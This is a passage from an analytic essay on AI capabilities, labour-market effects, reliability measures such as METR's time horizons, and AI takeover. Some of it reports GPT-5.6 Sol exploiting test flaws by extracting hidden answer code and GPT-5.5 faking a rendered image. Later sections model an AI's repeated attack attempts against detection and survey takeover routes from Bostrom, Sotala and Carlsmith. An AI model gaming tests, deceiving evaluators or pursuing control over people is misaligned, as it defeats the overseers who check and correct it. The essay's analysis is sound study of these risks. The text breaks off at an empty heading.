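Radiology is the standard modern example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. One study she cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting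 images. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Gans and Goldfarb's model would lead us to expect rising pay for the people who do the remaining tasks. But radiology is unusually sheltered. Regulators and insurers often require a doctor to read the scan, and demand for scans has grown. Some radiologists may owe their jobs more to those rules and that demand than to any gap in the machines' abilities.

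Early gains for workers can also reverse. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Korinek and Suh, models what happens as the share of automated tasks rises from zero to 100 percent. At first, workers get nearly all the benefit. Total wages then peak and fall while output keeps rising. High pay in 2025 could therefore reflect an early stage of the process Hinton predicted.

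### Whole projects and single tasks

Researchers have built tests that try to measure directly what current systems can do, since past occupations can't show this. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients on platforms such as Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and carry out many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

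In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators judged 46% of the deliverables poor and 36% incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

By the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score on the Remote Labor Index at 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists no newer models, so the most advanced current models may well do better. Some of the increase comes from the test setup, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours for each project, more professional software and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts.

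The O-ring model gives one way to read these scores. Suppose each project had ten steps and failing any one of them would make the whole project fail. A success rate of 2.5% would then mean that agents got each step right about 69% of the time, and 15.8% would mean about 83%. At 95% a step, they would complete 60% of the projects. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but where a single flaw ruins the work, steady improvement at each step produces very little success for a long time and then a great deal, so a low score can be a poor guide to the next one.

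AI systems did far better on OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared unlabelled work from a model and an expert. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

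| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must produce | A complete freelance project, often with images, video or 3D models | One piece of office work, often a document or spreadsheet |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Later best score | 15.8% (Fable 5, summer 2026) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |

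OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but gives no absolute score.

GDPval tests only part of each job, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of anybody's job. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, and left out physical work and tasks that need much tacit knowledge or communication with other people. The instructions contain everything a model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would point to better assistants for separate tasks, with people spending more of their time on planning,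 delegating and checking.

A benchmark's results depend heavily on which tasks it includes. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law and biology, and set tasks so hard that the best model scored 12%. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve teamwork, conversations with the client or physical labour, so it measures only part of what freelancers do.

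AI systems are also weak at checking work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching the fake required opening the model in design software, which AI agents still do badly. For now, a firm that delegates such work to AI needs a person who can judge its quality.

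### Young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, use ADP payroll data on millions of American workers to study whether firms are hiring fewer people. Their first paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations fared much better. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment in the younger group was 19% below that of peers.

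The economists suggest that language models are good at what people learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and bad at the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. If they are right, a system with this serious gap is already keeping beginners out of work by doing their tasks and leaving the rest to experienced staff.

The cause of the gap is disputed. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have led firms to cut junior jobs in software and similar fields. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found in 2025 that the gap remained when they compared workers within the same firm, and also when they excluded technology firms. These checks make a slump confined to certain firms an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against a general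 change in the kinds of beginners firms want. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the US labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

### Software

Programmers took up AI early, so their work is a good place to look for weak links. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from automated checks, and these problems lasted. The analysis suggests that the accumulated complexity slowed the developers down.

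Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied AI's effect on both the code that developers write and the software that people use. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

By the weak-link formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36% of the work of getting a release out. The true share may be quite different, since 180% is the top of a range and more activity isn't the same as more speed. But developers also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and find users, and these tasks may plausibly now limit how often they release.

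The study supports the claim that a machine has to cover more than one task to replace a team, but it is weaker evidence about how many people the team needs. With the time saved on coding, a firm that wants the same number of releases as before could employ fewer programmers.

### Redesigning the job

Critics of the argument reply that an employer can change the job to fit the machine. Suppose five towns each employ a bookkeeper at the waterworks, and each bookkeeper spends 80% of the week on billing and 20% on complaints. A program that can do the billing but cannot handle complaints cannot fill any of the five jobs. But the complaints from all five towns add up to one full-time job, so once the program takes over the billing, the towns can share one bookkeeper and dismiss the other four.

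Step 1 is false for those four people, who are out of work even though they did one of their tasks better than the program. They would keep their jobs only if the remaining work grew fivefold or the towns found something else for them to do. Demand grew that much for weavers, but there is no similar demand for more water bills.

Employers have often redesigned work in this way, and customers often take over part of it. Elevator operators disappeared after passengers began pressing the buttons themselves. Managers used word processors to type their own letters, and travellers used booking websites to do the searching that agents used to do. None of these machines could do everything the operator, typist or agent had done.

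Freelancers may be going through the same thing now. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. In 2025, writing projects had fallen by 32% and translation projects by 20%. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Half the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, yet the best agent failed more than four fifths of the index. Postings can fall even when agents fail most projects, because a client with a chatbot doesn't need an agent that can do the freelancer's whole job. The client can write the product description or fix the website with the chatbot's help instead of posting the project. A weak economy could also reduce postings, though it would not obviously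 affect beginners most.

Some freelancers gain from AI. Huxiu mentions a marketing consultant who used it to take on twice as many clients and whose hourly rate rose by 20%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits the O-ring model, in which people who can do the tasks that aren't automated become more valuable.

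### Where errors are costly

*AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, accepts that firms will reorganise work around AI but expects this to take decades. Its main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

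The essay expects adoption to be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Its authors had earlier collected about fifty examples of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Organisations mostly still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and rarely used more complex machine learning. Complex models are hard to test for every situation they might meet, and regulators demand evidence of safety. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop for similar reasons.

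The essay also cites an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and the forecast that change will take decades depends heavily on AI resembling electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity well, whereas a client on Upwork only has to open a chatbot. The essay notes that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs, and errors in their work are usually easy to correct.

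The two sides also disagree about what happens to people once their tasks are automated. The essay argues that automated work becomes cheap and people move on to other tasks, including some that don't exist yet and many that consist of controlling AI. Human labour might therefore still be needed even if machines one day did everything people do today. Mazeika and colleagues doubt that the past is a good guide. When electronic calculators replaced human calculators, those people could learn work that the machines couldn't do. A system with general cognitive skills might also learn the new work, perhaps sooner than people could.

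Different parts of the waterworks could therefore change at very different speeds. The town can fix a billing error with a refund and an apology, so the office may hand its accounts to a program as soon as the program is cheaper than a bookkeeper. An error in the dose of chlorine could poison people, so the town would probably keep a qualified operator at the treatment plant long after a machine could do most of the operator's work.

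## Must it make fewer mistakes than people?

A town that keeps a human operator at its treatment plant does so because it fears mistakes. Step 3 of the argument is the general rule that a system must make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. But mistakes can be counted in several ways, and a machine can do better than people on one measure and worse on another.

### Counting errors

Suppose the operator makes ten dosing errors in every thousand decisions and a machine makes four. The operator's colleagues know what mistakes tired people make, so they catch 95% of the operator's errors before the water leaves the plant, but they catch only half of the machine's. On average, 0.5 of the operator's errors and 2 of the machine's reach the town per thousand decisions. If each error is equally harmful, the machine does four times as much damage despite making fewer than half as many mistakes.

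The size of the worst error matters too. Ten doses that are slightly too strong may hurt nobody, while one a hundred times too strong could kill. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI will probably combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. MYCIN's advice on cholera was an error of this kind. Safeguards designed to catch human mistakes may miss such errors.

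Copies of a program also share their errors. If a thousand bookkeepers each get 1% of invoices wrong, their mistakes are mostly scattered. A thousand copies of one program may have the same average but all misread the same kind of invoice on the same day. Adding a second copy as a checker therefore helps less than adding a second person. If two people each miss 5% of errors independently, both will miss only 0.25%. If the second checker is a copy that misses the same errors as the first, as many as 5% get through. However, a single correction can repair every copy, whereas each new bookkeeper has to learn to avoid the mistake.

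### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how reliably AI systems complete long pieces of work is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The paper found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

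Time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For an employer, this is better than even odds on every task if someone can tell beforehand which tasks the model always gets right. Otherwise it is worse, because running the model again doesn't help on tasks it always fails.

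### A half-life for AI agents

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model. It describes radioactive decay as well, and Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. If T is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, then:

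chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This pattern can arise when a task consists of many steps in a row and every step must succeed, as in the O-ring model. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

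The model also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives:

0.8 = 2^(−t/T)

t = T × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 T

As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 51% chance (0.8³) of completing all three. Its 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon. By the same reasoning, its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

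The table below compares the prediction with METR's measurements. The GPT-5 figures come secondhand from a post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's older set of tasks, and the Claude Mythos Preview figures come from its newer set, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
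| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

All four models have shorter 80% horizons than a constant hazard rate predicts. Ord considered the first result close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were. The gap for Opus 4.5 is much harder to attribute to noise, because its 80% horizon is less than a third of the predicted length. Agents with long 50% horizons have therefore been less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply.

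### Why reliability is hard to extrapolate

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that allows the hazard to change during a task. The analysis uses a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that determines the direction of the change. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and k is about 0.37 for the people who tried the same tasks. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

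Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs at least 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

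Part of the apparent fall in hazard may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. Average success is then 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, it would fall from 47% to 22%. The curve flattens because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at ten hours, so further failures come almost entirely from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot rule it out, however precisely anyone measures them.

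Zhao then looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed, which can separate the two explanations under assumptions that can't be tested on METR's data. The main analyses give no clear sign that the hazard falls within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggest that it may rise, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. But the results would look the same if tasks got harder for the agent faster than they got longer for people. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao reports checking the proofs but using AI assistants for much of the mathematics and drafting. Still, it gives good reason not to conclude that agents have become better at recovering from errors just because the overall curve is flatter than Ord first expected.

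The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, but that beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may partly explain the result for Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the two-to-thirty-minute range, where a small change in success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

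### Longer tasks and real work

METR warns that Time Horizon 1.1 cannot reliably measure above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

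Cheating also complicates the measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

METR also cautions that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI system can do a day of anyone's job. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times come from people new to the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop a lot when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

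The difference can be large, as figures from inside AI companies show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. On Ord's original model, an agent with a half-life of one 40-hour week should complete about 95% of three-hour tasks and 90% of six-hour ones.

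The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI counts tasks that its agents finish without help, and those tasks depend on knowledge of the company's own code and plans. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. But different definitions probably don't explain all of such a wide gap. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than those it can complete in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Naam thinks this happens because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of ordinary work.

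OpenAI's agents are still heavily used, since a researcher can tolerate many failures when someone checks the results. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A system can therefore take over a lot of work while making more mistakes than the people it works for, as long as those people can catch the mistakes without much effort.

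### Driverless taxis

Taxi passengers can't check a driver's work in this way, because an error at a junction does damage within a second or two. Driverless taxis are therefore a harder test of step 3. They also test step 1, since the software can drive but cannot draft a lease or clear a drain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon measure to self-driving, but with less detailed data than METR has for software. Crashes per mile are a more useful figure for a taxi service.

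Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They used police reports from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

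Waymo has an interest in the result, and its own staff chose the human benchmark. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. It counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where it would have expected about 26 from human drivers. Neither comparison covers enough miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Roughly 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average human driving would be expected to produce less than one death.

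The cars achieved these figures under favourable conditions. Waymo chooses the streets it serves and maps them in detail beforehand, and during the period Kusano and colleagues studied, it carried the public on ordinary streets but not on motorways. A human taxi driver can take a passenger to a village that no taxi company has mapped. Waymo also employs people who respond when a car requests help with a confusing scene. They can suggest a path, but the car does the driving. Other staff charge and clean the cars and fetch any that get stuck. Waymo has divided the taxi driver's job between the software and these workers, much as the five towns divided the bookkeeper's.

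Errors shared by every copy of a system have been a recurring problem. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm, and there were so many requests at once that some cars stood still and blocked traffic. Human drivers might have been confused too, but thousands of them would not all have been waiting for a reply from the same office. That month Waymo also recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children.

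A good average safety record also did not protect Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Few human drivers would have done that. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors later gave up the taxi business.

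Waymo's record contradicts step 1 for this role, because a specialised system does most of a driver's work despite large gaps in its abilities everywhere else. The record fits step 3 better. A company would struggle to keep its permits if its cars injured more people than human drivers did, so a low error rate is close to a condition for staying in business. Regulators and customers can enforce that condition by withdrawing their consent, so it limits which machines people will accept in a role. It has no direct bearing on a machine that does harm without anyone's permission.

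### The 2013 exchange

In a 2013 debate on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that something "not better than humans at preventing errors is no existential risk". From this premise, the commenter argued that to create a machine better than people at avoiding errors, its makers would first have to become much better at avoiding them themselves, and that they would then not create a machine that threatened humanity by mistake.

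In the commenter's experience with ordinary software, a broken program usually crashes, freezes or stops, which makes it less dangerous. People who fear general AI seemed to the commenter to be describing a machine that works superbly in every respect except that it does something its makers never wanted. The commenter found it implausible that all the errors would be of that one kind.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore discussed a thought experiment in which somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine while they protest that they don't want this. Loosemore argued that a machine that could not see the contradiction would be incompetent elsewhere too. It would have to grasp many other subtleties to stop people from shutting it down. He saw no reason to expect that of a machine that had missed something so easy,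 and said that anyone who thought otherwise had to prove it.

Rob Bensinger's central claim, in the essay Loosemore was commenting on, is that understanding a wish is different from caring about it. A machine could know that people don't want the drip and still go ahead, because its makers gave it a goal that the drip satisfies. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes the same view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that such a machine would listen to the protests, understand that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, and carry on. In that case the machine has made no error of reasoning, so its going ahead with the drip is no evidence that it would be clumsy at stopping people from unplugging it.

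Bensinger also offered an explanation for why the errors would fall in one place. A machine that reasons badly fails at its tasks, so its makers notice and correct it. They won't notice a wrong goal in the same way, because a machine can be effective at nearly everything while pursuing it. The first commenter's argument is weakest here, because it treats the ability to prevent errors as a single skill.

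Loosemore's argument still applies to a machine that misunderstands its instructions, since the gap behind MYCIN's advice on cholera would have spoiled its advice on many other patients. Later commenters have also objected that Bensinger's essay assumes programmers write the machine's goal by hand. Developers of language models can use a model's understanding of written principles to shape its behaviour, so understanding and behaviour are less separate than Bensinger supposed. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that a model's behaviour can still depart from what it understands. The model was skilful enough to find hidden source code, and it used that skill for something the task did not allow. The evidence is modest, because this happened in a software test and METR believes that the wording of prompts can also affect how often models cheat, but it is an actual case of a competent system doing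 the wrong thing.

### One success may be enough

Anyone who holds a role in which errors are serious has to succeed nearly every time. An operator who gets the day's chlorine dose right 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of completing 250 working days without an error (0.99²⁵⁰). At 99.9%, the chance is 78%. By contrast, a burglar who tries the doors along a street needs to find only one unlocked, as long as he isn't caught first.

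A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort, for example because people discover the system and shut it down. After a failure that doesn't end the effort, the system tries again with the same chances as before. If P is the chance that it succeeds eventually, then:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

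P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 0.3 and d at 0.2, P is 0.3 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.68. A system that fails in 70% of its attempts would therefore probably still achieve its goal. The table gives P for other values of p and d.

| Chance of success per attempt | d = 0.02 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 68% | 35% |
| 5% | 72% | 21% | 6% |
| 1% | 34% | 5% | 1% |

How often people catch a system's failures can affect the outcome as much as how often it fails. A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a one-in-three chance of eventually succeeding if people stop it after only 2% of its failures. Even a system that succeeds in 30% of its attempts gains little from trying again if people stop it after 80% of its failures.

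Ord's model can supply a value for p. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the system has a half-life of 16 hours on work of that kind. Its chance of success per attempt, p, is then 2^(−40/16), or about 18%. If d is 0.2, its chance of eventual success is 52%. METR's results cast doubt on the model's assumption of a constant hazard rate, so the 18% is only an illustration.

The calculation assumes that the system can try as often as it likes, that one success is enough, and that p and d stay the same. People would probably become more alert after the first few failures, which would lower p and raise d. The system might also learn from its failures, which would raise p. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and GPT-5's results show that this can be far from true. If a p of 0.3 means that the system always succeeds against 30% of targets and never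 against the rest, repeated attempts on the same target leave its overall chance at 0.3. To improve that chance, it would have to move on to other targets.

The assumption that one success is enough fits some outcomes better than others. It may hold for an act that does its damage at once, such as releasing a poison. Seizing the town's valves could also require only one success, but keeping control of them is something like a job. The system would have to keep succeeding day after day, and a single lapse might give the townspeople a chance to cut the power.

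## What abilities would a system need to take control from people?

A system that had seized the town's valves would need several abilities to keep control of them. It would have to foresee what the townspeople might try, protect its own computers and find people willing to repair the pumps. Writers on AI takeover disagree about how many such abilities a system would need and whether it could start with one and acquire the rest.

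### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines superintelligence as covering "virtually all domains of interest". This definition describes the end of a process. It doesn't imply that a machine must reach that level before it can take over, so it isn't evidence that Bostrom supports step 1. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" as the abilities that would matter most along the way.

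| Superpower | What it could give a system |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Better AI systems, including better versions of itself |
| Strategising | Plans that reach distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Help from people, including those who guard it |
| Hacking | Other people's computers, money and machinery |
| Technology research | New weapons and tools for surveillance |
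| Economic productivity | Money for equipment, services and influence |

Bostrom argues that a system skilled only at AI research could acquire the other abilities. It would improve its own design, and the improved version would be better at AI research and could improve the design again. If this continued, some later version could learn strategy, persuasion and hacking. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of Bostrom, concludes that an intelligence explosion requires only the domains that concern improving intelligence. Bostrom also describes a slower route, in which a system that is good only at strategy gets human researchers to make it more intelligent.

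### Positions that ask for less

Other writers think a system could be dangerous without becoming a superintelligence. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala imagines a system that has only the abilities it needs to take over the world. It might be bad at nursing, poetry and most of science. People should still fear it as much as a superintelligence, because those abilities are the only reason they fear a superintelligence.

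The thought experiment shows that a system wouldn't need abilities in every domain, but not that it would need only a few. Sotala says he has no complete list. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare because each could do major damage. He also points out that the skill a system would need depends on its surroundings. An attacker needs more skill in biological warfare if the world has good defences against disease, and a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

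Sotala also sets a lower threshold for success than Bostrom does. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is enough technological and other advantage to achieve complete world domination. A system that wiped out much of humanity but was destroyed in the process would not have had this advantage. Sotala therefore adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

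Sotala argues that a system with rivals might attack before it can expect to win. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is an 80% chance that a competing AI will act first and prevent it from taking over. Waiting gives it only an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4), so it does better to act now, although it will probably fail. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many half-capable systems reason this way, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The scenario assumes that these systems have goals of their own and would rather gamble than lose them.

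People might also hand over control. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. This system only needs to be very good at the work its owners gave it, and doesn't need to hack or manipulate anyone. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list voluntary handover as one of three ways in which AI systems might gain power. Another is "supercapability", meaning great skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power, which they say does not require a unified general intelligence. The third is "supernumerosity". Because software is easy to copy, a large population of cooperating systems might gain power through numbers even if no single one was exceptional.

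In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) writes that an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, because it only needs to be superior to humans "in a few strategic domains". He says this in his conclusions, without naming the domains or saying how superior the AI would have to be. He states the critics' view clearly but offers little support for it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more precise. He considers systems that meet three conditions:

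- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military or political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The model is good enough to predict what would follow if the system gained or kept power over people. For example, the system could judge about as well as a person what would happen if it resisted being switched off.

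The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Writing a business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner, because the model may have no objective that the plan serves.

Planning and strategic awareness are not specialist subjects like virology or contract law. A system could have all human knowledge and still not try to gain power. Carlsmith's conditions therefore imply that mastering every domain is neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

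Carlsmith's first condition is deliberately loose, and he warns that it may include systems that would not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He knows of no threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. As a more precise alternative, he suggests the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is almost the complete coverage of steps 1 and 2, although he thinks the danger could arise earlier.

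### Positions that ask for more

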